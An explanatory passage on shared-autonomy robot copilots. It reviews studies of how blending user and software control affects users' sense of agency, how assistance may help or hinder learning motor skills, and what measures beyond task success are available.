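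Agency ratings fell as $w$ rose. The software always had the right goal, so wrong guesses can't explain the decline. The joystick still controlled when and how fast the arm moved, even at $w = 1$, when its direction no longer mattered, but this was evidently not enough to preserve the feeling of control.

Agency ratings were higher on trials with longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52). The relationship is loose, and on some highly assisted trials the path was nearly direct and the agency rating was still above neutral. The calculation treated the 120 ratings from 24 people as independent, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

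Collier and colleagues propose estimating part of the sense of agency during use, from the angle between the person's command and the movement the robot executes:

$$\theta_d = \operatorname{arctan2}\big(|a_{\text{output}} \times a_{\text{user}}|,\; a_{\text{output}} \cdot a_{\text{user}}\big)$$

If the person pushes right and the software would go forward at the same speed, the angle is 18° at $w = 0.25$, 45° at 0.5 and 72° at 0.75. If both choose the same direction, the angle is zero at any weight. Heavy assistance therefore doesn't have to feel like a loss of control when the person is steering well. In the study, larger average angles tended to go with lower agency ratings.

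Participants could then set $w$ themselves with a dial while grasping a thin bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in 4.7%. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't move it during the task. Collier and colleagues think using the dial while steering may have been too demanding. Most participants also failed to notice a difference of 0.1 between two settings, so the setting a user chooses can't measure what they want very precisely.

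The kitchen study also measured participants' sense of agency. The level of automation had a small overall effect on how much they felt in control ($p = 0.046$), but no two levels differed significantly. The clearest trend was that participants felt more in control in the middle condition than under full automation. The level of automation had no significant effect on feelings of helplessness.

Assistance can also strengthen the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments outside assistive robotics in which more automation improved it. This may be because people who reach their intended target more often with help see a closer match between intention and result. That explanation fits the comparator model if people compare outcomes as well as individual movements.

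### What happens to skill

Most copilots earn reward for what they and the pilot achieve together. This reward doesn't depend on how well the pilot can perform alone, so training doesn't encourage the copilot to improve the pilot's skill.

A direct test would measure everyone's solo performance, have half the group practice with the copilot and half without it, and then measure everyone's solo performance again. Suppose both groups start with a 20% success rate. The assisted group succeeds in 70% of its practice attempts but only 30% of its solo attempts afterward, while the other group reaches 40% alone. The copilot would then have raised performance during practice but reduced learning by 10 percentage points. Comparing assisted with unassisted flying would show only the improvement during practice.

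Data from the 2018 Lunar Lander study could offer a clue about how assistance affects a person's own skill, though the study wasn't designed to measure this. Some participants played alone only after 30 attempts with the copilot. Comparing their solo scores with those of people who played alone first would show whether assisted practice carries over to solo play. It couldn't show whether assisted practice teaches more or less than solo practice, because nobody played alone throughout.

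Assistance could help or hinder a person's learning. A copilot that keeps the lander upright may stop a novice from learning to do it themselves, but it also lets them practice the final approach, which someone who keeps crashing early rarely reaches.

For people with motor impairments, continuing to use their physical abilities may matter more than a score in a game. *Exploring a GPT-based large language model for variable autonomy* cites research suggesting that fully autonomous robots may discourage them from using the abilities they still have. Shared autonomy might reduce this problem by requiring continued input. Gopinath and colleagues note that a user's need for help can rise with a degenerative disease or fall with successful rehabilitation, so a fixed level of assistance may stop being suitable.

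An agent can also deliberately help people learn. Chan and colleagues tested a version of the bandit in which the agent moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained agent began by trying all the arms so the person could learn what each was like. It then observed the person's choices and finally used what those choices revealed. When trained for a person who already knew the best arm, the agent skipped the first stage. The agent taught only because the person's knowledge would later improve its own decisions, and the person learned about their own preferences, not a motor skill.

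A copilot for teaching motor skills would need a reward that depends on how well the pilot later performs alone. Designers could also withdraw help gradually, for instance by raising the penalty on each intervention as the pilot improves. The pilot's success rate might then fall during training even though the teaching was working.

### Measuring more than task success

In the bottle experiment, the robot that earned the most task reward ignored its user, and participants trusted it least. Questionnaires on trust, workload and agency can reveal this kind of problem, but people usually fill them in after the task. Psychologists also use an indirect measure of agency called *intentional binding*, in which people estimate the delay between an action and its effect. They tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the effect themselves.

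To adjust its help, a copilot needs a signal it can measure while the machine is moving, and the disagreement angle is one. But minimizing the angle alone would be a poor objective, because a copilot that never intervenes always scores zero. The angle would have to be one term in a reward that also includes task performance.

Low disagreement can also mean that the person has given in. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, the penalty disappears whether the robot follows the person or the person switches to the robot's goal. A user who has stopped trying to correct the robot would produce the same result. The researchers could detect the switch because they had asked each participant to choose a bottle before the first trial. In ordinary use, a copilot that records only joystick commands has no stated goal to compare with the outcome.
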